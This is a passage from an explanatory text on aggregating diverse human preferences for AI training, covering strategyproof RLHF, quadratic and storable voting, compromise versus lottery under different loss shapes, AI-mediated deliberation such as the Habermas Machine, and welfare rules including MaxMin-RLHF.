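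Majority voting on every query and copying a randomly drawn person both fit this description. Pooled RLHF also fits it if annotators make no errors and the other assumptions of the random-annotator theorem hold. Under those conditions, an annotator gains nothing by lying. The incentive to rank a rival answer dishonestly low returns when more than two answers compete and the developer deploys only the top-scoring one.

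Voting by issues is strategyproof because it ignores how strongly people feel. In YES OR NO, copying a random person gives Y 40% of the time, so total utility is slightly lower than with a coin toss. The loss is worst when a few people care greatly and a large majority leans weakly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where copying a random person lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. However, they inferred each person's utilities from that person's choices alone, so they could have missed strong feelings among people who choose consistently.

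*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the step before this one, in which the developer estimates each labeller's preferences from noisy comparisons. A labeller can misreport by answering as if they had different preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one way to exaggerate is to choose more consistently, since this makes their preferences look stronger.

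Their simplest example has two labellers, who each care about a different feature, and two answers. Answer a provides 0.5 units of each feature, and answer b provides 0.75 units of the first labeller's feature and none of the second's. If both report honestly, the total is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a wins. If the first labeller answers as if their feature mattered three times as much, the totals become 2 and 2.25, and b wins. The first labeller's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

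Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can manipulate two existing methods for learning from diverse labellers. One maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller. The other maximises total welfare, and a single dishonest labeller can make its result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one in which labellers can't gain by lying, can in the worst case deliver no more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of labellers. For example, suppose each of ten labellers values their own favourite answer at 1, everyone else's favourite at 0, and a shared compromise at 0.99. Drawing a labeller at random and using their favourite gives an average utility of 0.1, while the compromise would give 0.99.

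To do better, they assume that the trained model can set every feature independently of the others, so that no choice about one feature limits the choices about another. They then propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of feature weights that makes a labeller's answers most probable. It works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately, along with a region of other weights that the answers could plausibly reflect.
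2. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median across labellers, one feature at a time.
3. Give each possible policy the lowest score it gets under any of these medians, and choose the policy whose lowest score is highest.

With d features, k labellers and n comparisons per labeller, nobody can gain more than roughly √(d/n) by misreporting, provided the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. The shortfall in total welfare is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and a factor for coverage. The guarantee requires a lot of data because, if the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

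The guarantee also relies on the median of labellers' weights approaching their mean as more labellers join. That is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly on both sides of the average, but not when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. If the jokes are a single feature with a weight of 1 for 60% of people and −3 for 40%, the mean is −0.6 and the median is 1. The median gives X however many labellers join. The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful, since an assistant can't freely make its answers both shorter and more detailed.

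### Making votes costly

A rule can respond to intensity without inviting exaggeration if people have to give something up to express it. Quadratic voting does this by charging v² for v votes, in money or in credits. Suppose a person would pay u to get their way, and each extra vote raises the chance of that by p. The net benefit of buying v votes is

$$u\,p\,v - v^2$$

An extra vote is worth pu and costs about 2v, so the person stops buying at v = pu/2. If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to intensity, and the side that would pay more in total gets more votes. In YES OR NO, if each member of the majority buys one vote, each member of the minority buys three and pays nine times as much. For every 100 people, Y gets 120 votes and X gets 60.

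Lalley and Weyl (2014) explain in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price leads people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care, because the cost of one more vote then rises by the same amount with each vote bought. With a flat price per vote, people would buy either no votes or as many as they could afford. With a cubic price, someone who cares three times as much would buy only 1.7 times as many votes.

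Developers would more likely hand out credits than charge money. If people spend equal budgets across several issues and again assume that every vote has the same chance of mattering, Casella and Sanchez show that the best number of votes on issue k is proportional to

$$\frac{u_{k}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j} u_{j}^2}}$$

where u_k is the person's stake in that issue. This is the same figure as rescaling by variance gives. With 100 credits each, the people in the table of ten issues would buy 3.2, 7.1, 3.2 and 9.6 votes on the jokes. So quadratic voting with credits gives people a reason to reveal their priorities honestly, but it has the same blind spot as rescaling. Someone who cares intensely about everything gets no more votes than someone who is mild about everything.

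Storable votes are a simpler version in which each extra vote on an issue uses up no more of a person's budget than the last. People get either a stock of votes to distribute as they like, or one ordinary vote per issue plus a bonus vote for the issue they care about most. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, reports laboratory experiments in which people cast more votes when they cared more. They didn't use the theoretically best strategies, but the overall benefit was very close to what theory predicted.

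### Where quadratic voting can fail

Quadratic voting rewards people who spread their spending over several accounts. One account with nine credits can buy three votes, while nine accounts with one credit each can buy nine. An organised group can beat a larger unorganised one by asking members with no opinion to vote its way, and one person can do the same with fake accounts. The risk is serious on an open feedback page and smaller with a panel whose identities the developer has checked.

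If people buy votes with money, wealth also affects how many they buy. Someone who values a dollar a tenth as much as another person does will pay ten times as many dollars for the same strength of preference, and so will buy ten times as many votes. Giving everyone equal credits removes this advantage but has the blind spot just described.

The derivation also assumed that everyone has the same chance of changing the result, which Lalley and Weyl prove is false when voters act strategically. If people on average favour one side, someone with an extreme preference for the other may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that the electorate contains such a person falls in inverse proportion to its size, so the expected loss of welfare still approaches zero as the electorate grows. Lalley and Weyl assume an upper limit on how much anyone can care, so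 their proof does not cover fanatics.

Real voters are unlikely to calculate any of this. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, expect social and psychological forces to determine most of what people do under quadratic voting. One annotator among thousands has almost no chance of changing a model's behaviour, and may spend credits to make a statement. This might be harmless if everyone does it to the same degree. *One Man, One Bid* reports a laboratory test of a related bidding mechanism. Participants' behaviour was consistent with overestimating their chance of being decisive, but this hardly reduced the gains over ordinary voting.

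### Evidence from votes and surveys

Casella and Sanchez tested both systems on four measures that campaigners were preparing for California's November 2016 ballot. The measures covered bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public bonds. They recruited 647 Californians online, asked how they would vote, and had them divide 100 points among the measures by importance. Among those who gave usable responses, 306 then placed one bonus vote and 313 used a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group could cast four ordinary votes, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5, or one worth 2.

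All four results were the same as under majority voting. To find out how often the results might differ, the researchers drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group and tried four assumptions about how people vote. The table shows averages over these assumptions. A welfare score of 0% means doing no better than coin tosses, and 100% means every measure goes to the side with more points.

| System | Simulations with at least one minority victory | Welfare score | Majority voting in the same simulations |
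|---|---|---|---|
| Storable votes | 35% | 85% | 71% |
| Quadratic voting | 30% | 98% | 94% |

The differences in welfare were not statistically significant within either group. When the simulations used people's own votes, total welfare fell in 28% of the cases with a minority victory under storable votes and in 36% under quadratic voting. One reason for the quadratic voting figure may be that 40% of people put everything into a single vote, when theory recommended this for only 24%.

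Everyone also had the same total number of points, so welfare in this test means agreement with people's relative priorities. The test can't show whether either system helps people who have more at stake overall.

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared quadratic voting with Likert scales, the usual agree–disagree ratings. Its 3,198 American respondents gave opinions on ten policies, such as raising the minimum wage. About a third used a seven-point scale, a third spent 100 credits on votes, and a third did both. Among those who did both, 13.1% expressed strong views on at least eight policies when using the scale, but only 7.2% did so with credits. People using credits revised their answers five times on average, compared with once for those using the scale.

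The credits also distinguished between people whom the scale grouped together. Quarfoot and colleagues asked people to tick the issues they wanted more information about so that they could act. Among those who gave a policy the top rating, 42.3% ticked it, as did 42.8% of those who bought at least three votes in favour. But within the second group, people who bought exactly three votes were less likely to tick it than people who bought four or more. This is weak evidence about real action, because ticking a box takes little effort. Some people also seem to have bought votes on issues they were neutral about, just to use up their credits. Respondents liked the credits slightly less than the scale, rating the experience 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5.

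Credits may not be necessary to get this benefit. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned Americans to a survey that used ordinary ratings, ratings plus a question about how important each issue was to the respondent, or quadratic voting. They found that both the importance questions and quadratic voting were better than ratings alone at identifying people who cared enough about an issue to act on their opinion.

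A developer's choice between the two depends on whether respondents expect their answers to change anything. Nobody gains by exaggerating in an ordinary survey, so importance questions are an easy way to learn about priorities or to set a voting threshold in advance. If the answers will directly determine how an assistant behaves, people can claim that every issue is vital without giving anything up. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) makes the same distinction between systems that let people assign scores freely, which do nothing to restrain extreme answers, and systems in which people have to buy their votes.

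A developer who uses credits also decides which issues people can spend them on, and that can change the result. Suppose the developer splits the question about religious jokes into nine, one for each kind of joke, so that there are eighteen issues instead of ten. Each new question has the same stakes as the original. A member of the minority now has to spread most of their credits over the nine questions and can cast only 3.2 votes on each, while a member of the majority casts 2.4. The minority member casts less than one and a half times as many votes as the majority member, so X wins all nine.

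## When the midpoint is the best answer and when it is the worst

Vote budgets help a developer decide which side wins an issue. In FRANKNESS neither side has to win, because the developer can choose a setting between group A's favourite of 2 and group B's favourite of 8. Whether that is wise depends on how quickly people's satisfaction falls as the setting moves away from their favourite, which the example does not yet specify.

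### How fast dissatisfaction grows

A person's loss is the utility they give up by not getting their favourite setting. Suppose for now that both groups care equally. If loss grows with the square of the distance, a setting 6 points off is 36 times as bad as one that is 1 point off. The average loss at a setting s is then

$$0.6\,(s-2)^2 + 0.4\,(s-8)^2$$

This is lowest at 4.4, the mean of everyone's favourites. Large misses count so heavily that a moderate miss for everyone is better than a large miss for anyone.

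If loss is proportional to distance, each step from 2 towards 8 adds as much loss for each member of A as it removes for each member of B. A has more members, so every step increases the total loss, and 2 is best.

People might also be satisfied anywhere within 1 point of their favourite and equally dissatisfied everywhere else. If each dissatisfied person counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is the share of people who are dissatisfied.

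| How loss grows | Average loss at 2 | At 4.4 | At 5 | At 8 | Best of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of distance | 14.4 | 8.64 | 9.0 | 21.6 | 4.4 |
| Proportional to distance | 2.4 | 2.88 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Satisfied only within 1 point | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 |

The rows use different units, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. In the last row the average satisfies nobody, so it is worse than giving everyone the minority's favourite, which would satisfy 40%.

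Squared loss picks the mean of people's favourites, proportional loss picks the median, and all-or-nothing loss picks roughly the mode, the most crowded stretch of the scale. If most users wanted something near 4 and fewer wanted each setting further away, all three would be close together and the shape of the loss would matter little to the developer. It matters in FRANKNESS because the users form two clusters with nobody in between.

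Other shapes lie between squared and proportional loss. Suppose loss is the distance raised to some power p greater than 1, and let x be the distance of the best setting from A's favourite. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\frac{x}{6-x} = \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

The best setting is 2.7 when p is 1.2, 3.8 when p is 1.5, 4.4 when p is 2 and 4.7 when p is 3. It approaches 5 only as p grows without limit. So when both groups care equally, the exact midpoint, which many people call splitting the difference, is never the best setting here.

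### When group B cares three times as much

If every loss in group B counts three times, B's 40% carries a weight of 1.2 against A's 0.6.

| How loss grows | Average loss at 2 | At 4.4 | At 6 | At 8 | Best of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of distance | 43.2 | 19.0 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 6 |
| Proportional to distance | 7.2 | 5.76 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Satisfied only within 1 point | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 8 |

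With squared loss, the best setting moves gradually as B's intensity rises. It reaches 5 when members of B care one and a half times as much as members of A, which was also the tipping point in YES OR NO. With the other two shapes, the best setting jumps from 2 to 8 at that ratio.

A developer who estimates the ratio at 1.6 when it is 1.4 would therefore pick the wrong end of the scale under proportional loss, while under squared loss the setting would be off by only 0.2. Picking the wrong end hardly changes the average loss, since the two ends are nearly tied at that point, but one group bears all of the loss.

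### Drawing lots instead

The developer could also draw lots, using 2 with 60% probability and 8 with 40% probability. The mean setting is also 4.4. In the table, both groups again care equally.

| How loss grows | Average loss with the lottery | Average loss at 4.4 | Preferred by both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of distance | 17.28 | 8.64 | 4.4 |
| Proportional to distance | 2.88 | 2.88 | Neither |
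| Satisfied only within 1 point | 0.48 | 1.0 | The lottery |

With squared loss, a member of A expects to lose 14.4 from the lottery and 5.76 from a fixed 4.4, while a member of B expects to lose 21.6 and 12.96. With all-or-nothing loss, the lottery gives A's members what they want 60% of the time and B's members 40% of the time, while a fixed 4.4 never satisfies either group. In each case both groups do better with the same option, so choosing between the compromise and the lottery doesn't require comparing A's feelings with B's. The choice depends only on whether each additional point of distance hurts more than the last, which favors the compromise, or less, which favors the lottery.

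Giving everybody 2 still has the lowest average loss in the all-or-nothing case, at 0.40 compared with 0.48 for the lottery. The lottery dissatisfies another 8% of people on average, but it gives group B the answer it prefers some of the time. Some developers would find that a reasonable trade-off for fairness. But if the assistant runs the lottery again for each conversation, a patient who asks the same question twice may get gentle support on Monday and survival figures on Tuesday.

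### Finding out which shape applies

A developer can ask people whether they would rather have a setting of 5 every time or a coin toss between 2 and 8. Someone in either group with squared loss prefers 5, someone with proportional loss is indifferent, and someone with all-or-nothing loss prefers the toss. It's better to show people an actual answer at each of the three settings than to describe the settings, because they may not know what a 5 sounds like. Their choices will partly reflect how much they dislike gambling, as in Sen's objection to Harsanyi, so it's useful to check them against people's ratings of the three answers.

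How much readers mind a near miss probably differs between topics. Readers who want a slightly shorter or more formal answer will usually tolerate one, but an answer half in Spanish and half in English is no use to someone who reads only one of them. A prognosis may be closer to the second case than it looks. At a setting of 5, the assistant might say that the illness is serious and that outcomes vary. Group A would have heard the bad news it hoped to avoid, and group B still wouldn't have the figures it wanted.

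### Trading one issue for another

Developers usually have more than one disagreement to settle, and groups often care about different ones. Suppose group A, with 60% of users, places a value of 1 on winning issue 1 and 9 on winning issue 2. Group B places a value of 8 on winning issue 1 and 2 on winning issue 2.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group gets its main issue | 9 | 8 | 8.6 |
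| A, the majority, wins both | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Halfway on both, worth half of winning | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Halfway on both, with squared loss | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Both groups prefer the trade to meeting halfway, so again nobody has to compare one group's utility with the other's. The last row assumes squared loss, which makes compromise more attractive because each side then loses only a quarter of what is at stake at a halfway setting, but both groups still prefer the trade. Group A would prefer compromise on both issues only if a halfway setting kept more than 90% of the value of winning, and Group B only if it kept more than 80%.

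The majority, A, has little reason to agree to this trade if it can win both votes, since it would give up 1 point so that B can gain 8. The voting rule therefore has to produce the trade, and quadratic voting with equal credits does so here. If each person has 100 credits, for every 100 users B outvotes A on issue 1 by 388 votes to 66, and A outvotes B on issue 2 by 596 to 97.

Trades require the groups to have different priorities. If both care most about issue 2, neither will concede it in exchange for another issue. The developer also has to decide the issues together. A team that votes separately on medical frankness and jokes will miss the trade, and training a reward model on comparisons that each concern one issue has the same problem.

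### Different answers for different users

These calculations assume the assistant behaves the same way with everybody. If it could give A's members 2 and B's members 8, the average loss would be zero under every loss shape. But in FRANKNESS it doesn't know which group a user belongs to. If it guesses and commits fully to the guess, then with proportional or all-or-nothing loss it beats the best single setting when more than 60% of guesses are right. With squared loss, more than 76% must be right, because each wrong guess produces a loss of 36. Demographics predict preferences so weakly that guesses based on them may well fall short of this, so it makes more sense to ask users what they prefer.

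A frightened patient learns something just from being asked, "Would you like the survival figures?" To avoid this, the assistant could collect the preference earlier, in its general settings, or it could start gently and offer more detail. Starting gently is safer because a patient can always ask for the figures but can't forget them after reading them. Even if having to ask bothers a member of B as much as a setting 3 points off would, starting gently gives an average squared loss of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, well below the 8.64 of the best single setting.

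An answer can also include several views, as the balanced answer did in the earlier example about a contested policy. This works when people mainly want their own view included. It fails when one group objects to the content itself, because a prognosis that includes both the gentle version and the blunt one still gives group A the blunt one.

In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh learn a collection of reward functions instead of one, to avoid reducing disagreement in the training data to what they call a "single majoritarian compromise". The collection has to be "pairwise calibrated": if 60% of annotators prefer one answer to another, 60% of the reward functions must score that answer higher. The method doesn't require labels showing which annotator belongs to which group, and they show that a small collection is enough for approximate calibration.

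Each reward function then produces its own policy, and the assistant can pick a policy at random or show several answers when opinion is divided. Picking at random suits people with all-or-nothing losses but works badly for people who could have accepted a middle setting. Showing several answers lets users choose but gives them more to read.

### What people ask for

When people describe what they want in their own words, they often attach conditions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, the dataset used earlier to test selection by lot. The survey asked participants to imagine giving an AI system a set of core principles. A researcher coded each answer for the values the participant requested or rejected.

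Many people distinguished between what an assistant should do by default, what it should do on request and what it should never do. One wanted no aggressive language "unless expressly requested", and another thought an assistant should sound human only if someone asked it to. A comparison between two answers can't record such a rule. It would show only that the annotator preferred the polite answer when nobody had asked for a rude one.

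Two topics divided people especially clearly:

| Topic | Share who mentioned it | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding or acting human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on content | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

The last three columns are percentages of those who mentioned the topic. Averaging "warm and empathetic" and "keep your distance" would give a lukewarm manner that few of these people requested. Making the behavior conditional might satisfy more of them. For instance, several respondents wanted guardrails that a user could override after a warning.

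Even people who made the same request could disagree about what it meant. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant citing sources or expert consensus, some meant presenting all sides, and some meant stating unpopular views.

Explicit requests for customisation were less common. About 12% of respondents wanted the assistant to adapt to the situation or the user, and 1% rejected this. The survey question invited people to say how behaviour should differ between contexts such as professional help and storytelling, so these requests weren't entirely spontaneous. But answers averaged only about 40 words, and people may have left out things they cared about. Coding the answers also required judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

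### When one person's setting affects others

Personal settings and conditions work best when only the user experiences the result. In YES OR NO, if members of the religion minded only being shown the jokes, a personal setting would end the conflict. If they mind the jokes being written and passed around, letting each user choose gives the majority X, so the developer has sided with the majority while appearing to let everyone choose.

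The same is true of an assistant that helps one user harass another, or one that writes a document for a whole team. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal by Kirk and others for "personalisation within bounds", in which people adjust an assistant as they like within rules the community sets. This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because everyone has to share the bounds and people still disagree about where they should be.

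### Looking for an option nobody proposed

A group may not have to choose between a midpoint and a winner if somebody thinks of a better option. In two sets of experiments with people in Britain, DeepMind researchers tested whether a language model could produce one.

In the earlier work, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked groups of four or five people to write their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla drafted 16 possible consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model then used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and the system picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. In all, 3,211 people took part in training and testing.

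About half of the discussions began with people on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of these, at least one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from everybody. When the researchers showed people both the system's statements and the other members' opinions, they preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time. This is a weak comparison, because the people who wrote the opinions weren't trying to speak for the group.

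In a better test, the researchers sometimes secretly left out one or two members' opinions to see whether the statements suited this particular group or would have pleased anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, though they rated the writing about equally good.

An example about speed limits shows what people can end up agreeing on. One person thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some lower ones reduced and better enforced, one was broadly content, and one wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The system endorsed the present limits, stricter enforcement near schools, and more education about fuel use and pollution, rather than a slightly lower limit. This is a new option, and possibly a good one, but the person who wanted lower limits still didn't get them.

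Bakker and colleagues also tried replacing the average with rules that favour the least satisfied member, and found no reliable difference in people's ratings. Perhaps a statement good enough to raise the average already appeals to dissenters. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the choice of rule to matter.

### The Habermas Machine

The later system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants, usually in groups of five. It again drafts statements and predicts what each person will think of them, but it uses the predictions to rank the drafts for each person. It then holds a simulated election under a voting rule that prevents near-identical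 drafts from splitting the vote. Participants rank the leading drafts, write private criticisms of the winner, and then rank revised statements.

The change from averages to rankings was deliberate. In a 2026 essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and others cite the problems of comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences and of people exaggerating that strength.

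To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals and, like the machine in this test, had only one attempt. In the main experiments, which included a round of criticism, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time.

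People's own views also moved closer together. The gap between the percentages of a group on each side, which is 100 points if everyone is on the same side, grew by about 8 points. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous views rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions didn't converge. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator had written the preferred statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything special about the machine.

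Minorities influenced the text. They made up 29% of their groups on average, and an analysis of the wording gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's views shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20–26%. A developer who used such a system to learn people's preferences would also be changing them to some extent.

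The same analysis placed every opinion and statement on a line from agreement to disagreement with the question, and 96% of the statements fell between the positions of the group's members. So the machine mostly found a middle position on the original question, and it added reasons, conditions and related proposals that made that position easier to accept. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement as a fair summary of a disagreement even if it doesn't match their own view, so high endorsement doesn't mean that they would be happy to live with a policy based on it.

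The team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Endorsement and convergence were similar to those in the first experiment. There was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the questions, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder case. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders wrote and voted on statements, first in three separate communities and then together. One of the two methods for selecting promising statements scored each by its lowest level of agreement in any group, so a larger group couldn't outvote a smaller one. A language model then merged the selected statements and improved the wording, human experts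 reviewed the results, and everyone voted again. The final texts, including demands to world leaders, had at least 84% support on every side. This was a practical project without a control group, and peacebuilders are presumably readier to agree than other Israelis and Palestinians.

Replacing the human participants with language models would make such exercises cheaper, but the agreement might not be real. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes a test in which model agents started from the beliefs real people had brought to a discussion of a puzzle. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had. Part of the difference came from people who never joined the discussion, but the gap was still substantial in groups where everyone took part. The test covered only one puzzle and two models.

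### Agreement on bland text

Critics of the Habermas Machine question whether agreement is the right goal. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe doubts that a consensus generator fits Habermas's theory because, according to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system gives humans a secondary role in their own deliberation. These objections matter most if the machine replaces public debate. For a developer who only needs a rule that users can accept, the more serious worry is that people agree because the text has no real content.

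Tessler and others concede in their essay that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The small groups in the experiments don't seem to have had this problem, since outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators. For larger groups, they suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the system would then look for agreement among clusters of tables. Nobody has shown that this keeps the final text informative. The final text can also depend on who sits at which table, which brings back the problem of boundaries between groups.

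Another remedy is to measure substance separately from support. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus. Under its scoring guide, a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may be popular and still deserve a low score for quality. A developer can also give up on producing a single text. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) has a model write a short list of statements for different groups, with instructions that each statement take one clear stance rather than list several viewpoints. *Habermolt* (2026) points to Pol.is, a platform that groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements and shows where they disagree. Both methods avoid blandness by leaving the final choice to someone else.

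*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that diplomats deliberately leave clauses vague so that states with different interests can sign the same treaty. But it also cites Coyle and Weller's observation that people who use machine learning in policy have to resolve this kind of ambiguity. An assistant has to give the patient some answer. Both groups in FRANKNESS might endorse "be honest and kind about a prognosis", and the developer would still have to choose between 2, 4.4 and 8. One way to check whether the groups agree on how the assistant should behave is to give the agreed text to several people who weren't in the discussion and ask them which of three sample answers it requires. If they pick different ones, the groups have agreed only on the wording.

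## Choosing the rule: the sum, the worst-off group, the product or a proportional share

Groups can endorse the same wording and still want different answers, so the developer needs a rule for choosing. Suppose an assistant can answer a question in three ways. Group A, with 60% of users, likes answer P best, and group B, with 40%, likes Q best. The third answer, R, is a compromise that both groups find fairly good.

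| Answer | Utility for A | Utility for B | Weighted sum | Minimum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 1 | 3.98 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Q | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 1 | 2.51 |

The weighted sum weights each group's utility by the group's size and picks P. Maximin picks R, which has the highest minimum utility. Nash welfare also picks R. It raises each group's utility to the power of the group's share of users and multiplies the results, so P scores 10^0.6 × 1^0.4, or about 3.98.

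A proportional rule gives each answer as often as people rank it first, which here means P 60% of the time and Q 40%. It never gives R, which nobody ranks first. A then gets 6.4 on average and B gets 4.6. The average over all users is 5.68, lower than R's 6.0.

The developer can also maximise the sum subject to a harm floor. If no group may fall below 3, the assistant can't always give P, because P leaves B with only 1. The average is highest within this limit when the assistant gives P 60% of the time and R 40%. A then gets 8.4, B gets exactly 3, and the average is 6.24.

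Nash welfare and maximin also give different results once mixtures are allowed. Under maximin, the assistant still gives R every time, but the product is highest when it gives P 12% of the time and R 88%. Compared with R alone, this mixture raises A's utility by 8% and lowers B's by 10%. The product still rises because A is the larger group.

### What each rule assumes about utilities

The utilities in the table are a developer's estimates, and their unit and zero are arbitrary. The next table keeps A's numbers fixed and rescales B's in ways that don't change B's preferences.

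| Change to B's utilities | Sum picks | Minimum picks | Product picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | R | R |
| Double them | Q | R | R |
| Divide them by 10 | P | Q | R |
| Add 10 to each | P | P | P |

The sum needs a common unit, since doubling B's numbers doubles B's influence. It doesn't need a common zero, because adding 10 to B's utilities raises every total by the same amount. The product needs a meaningful zero for each group but not a common unit. Maximin depends on whether B with a utility of 1 is worse off than A with a utility of 6, so both the unit and the zero have to match. The proportional rule gives P and Q in a 60 to 40 ratio in every row, because it uses only people's favourites.

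Apart from Harsanyi's theorem, the main argument for maximizing the sum is that it never means forgoing a gain that outweighs the losses. The main argument against it is that it puts no limit on those losses. If P were worth 20 to A, maximizing the sum would mean choosing P even if B's utility for it were −10.

Maximin protects whoever is worst off, but ignores how many people are in each group and how much everyone else loses. In YES OR NO, it picks Y because losing is three times as bad for each member of the minority, and it would still pick Y if the minority were 1% of users. In FRANKNESS, if both groups' losses grow with distance in the same way, it picks 5, the exact midpoint. Maximin can therefore make splitting the difference optimal, but it would pick the same point whether group B were 40% of users or 4%.

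Nash welfare is less extreme, since it takes group size into account and trades percentage gains against percentage losses. But any group with a utility of zero makes the whole product zero, so even a tiny group can veto an answer if the developer sets the zero point of that group's utility scale too high.

The proportional rule gives every group some of what it wants without requiring any comparisons between people. But it cannot identify a good compromise, and it treats a favourite option the same whether people want it mildly or desperately.

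### Training for the sum, the minimum or the product

To train for any of these three, a developer can fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. Let w_g be group g's share of users and U_g(π) the average utility that g's reward model predicts for policy π. Apart from the usual penalty for drift, training then maximises one of the following:

$$\text{Sum: } \sum_g w_g\,U_g(\pi) \qquad \text{Maximin: } \min_g U_g(\pi) \qquad \text{Nash: } \sum_g w_g \log U_g(\pi)$$

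Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to optimise. Nash welfare is unrelated to Nash learning from human feedback, despite the similar name.

The three objectives differ in how much weight they give each group during training. The sum always gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. Maximin gives all the weight to the worst-off group. Nash welfare gives each group a weight of w_g/U_g, which falls as the group becomes better off. If the model gives P, A's weight is 0.6/10 = 0.06 and B's is 0.4/1 = 0.4. If it gives R, A's weight is 0.10 and B's is 0.07.

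Maximin and Nash welfare need a zero point for each group's utility, and comparisons don't provide one. Adding 5 to every score in B's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can make A look like the worst-off group. The developer therefore has to choose a reference point, such as the utility each group gets from the model before training. The logarithm in Nash welfare also requires every group to be above its reference point, so Nash training can't start from a model that leaves any group at or below it.

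### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained language models with maximin when nobody had recorded which group each annotator belonged to. They found the groups with expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing who belongs together and refitting a model of each group:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
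2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes all of that person's choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Calculate the average reward that each group gets from the language model, and find the lowest.
5. Update the language model towards that group's reward, and repeat from step 4.

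They motivated this with what they call an impossibility result. If a single reward model learns from everyone, a group's shortfall compared with a model trained for that group alone has a lower bound. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. This explains why minorities do badly under pooled training, but it doesn't specifically support maximin, because no shared model can give two groups with opposite preferences what their own models would.

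The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while the maximin version produced short, positive ones. This shows that pooled training can overlook a minority even when satisfying it would leave the majority little worse off. But a review can easily be both positive and short, and each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so the test doesn't show what maximin does when the groups' preferences conflict.

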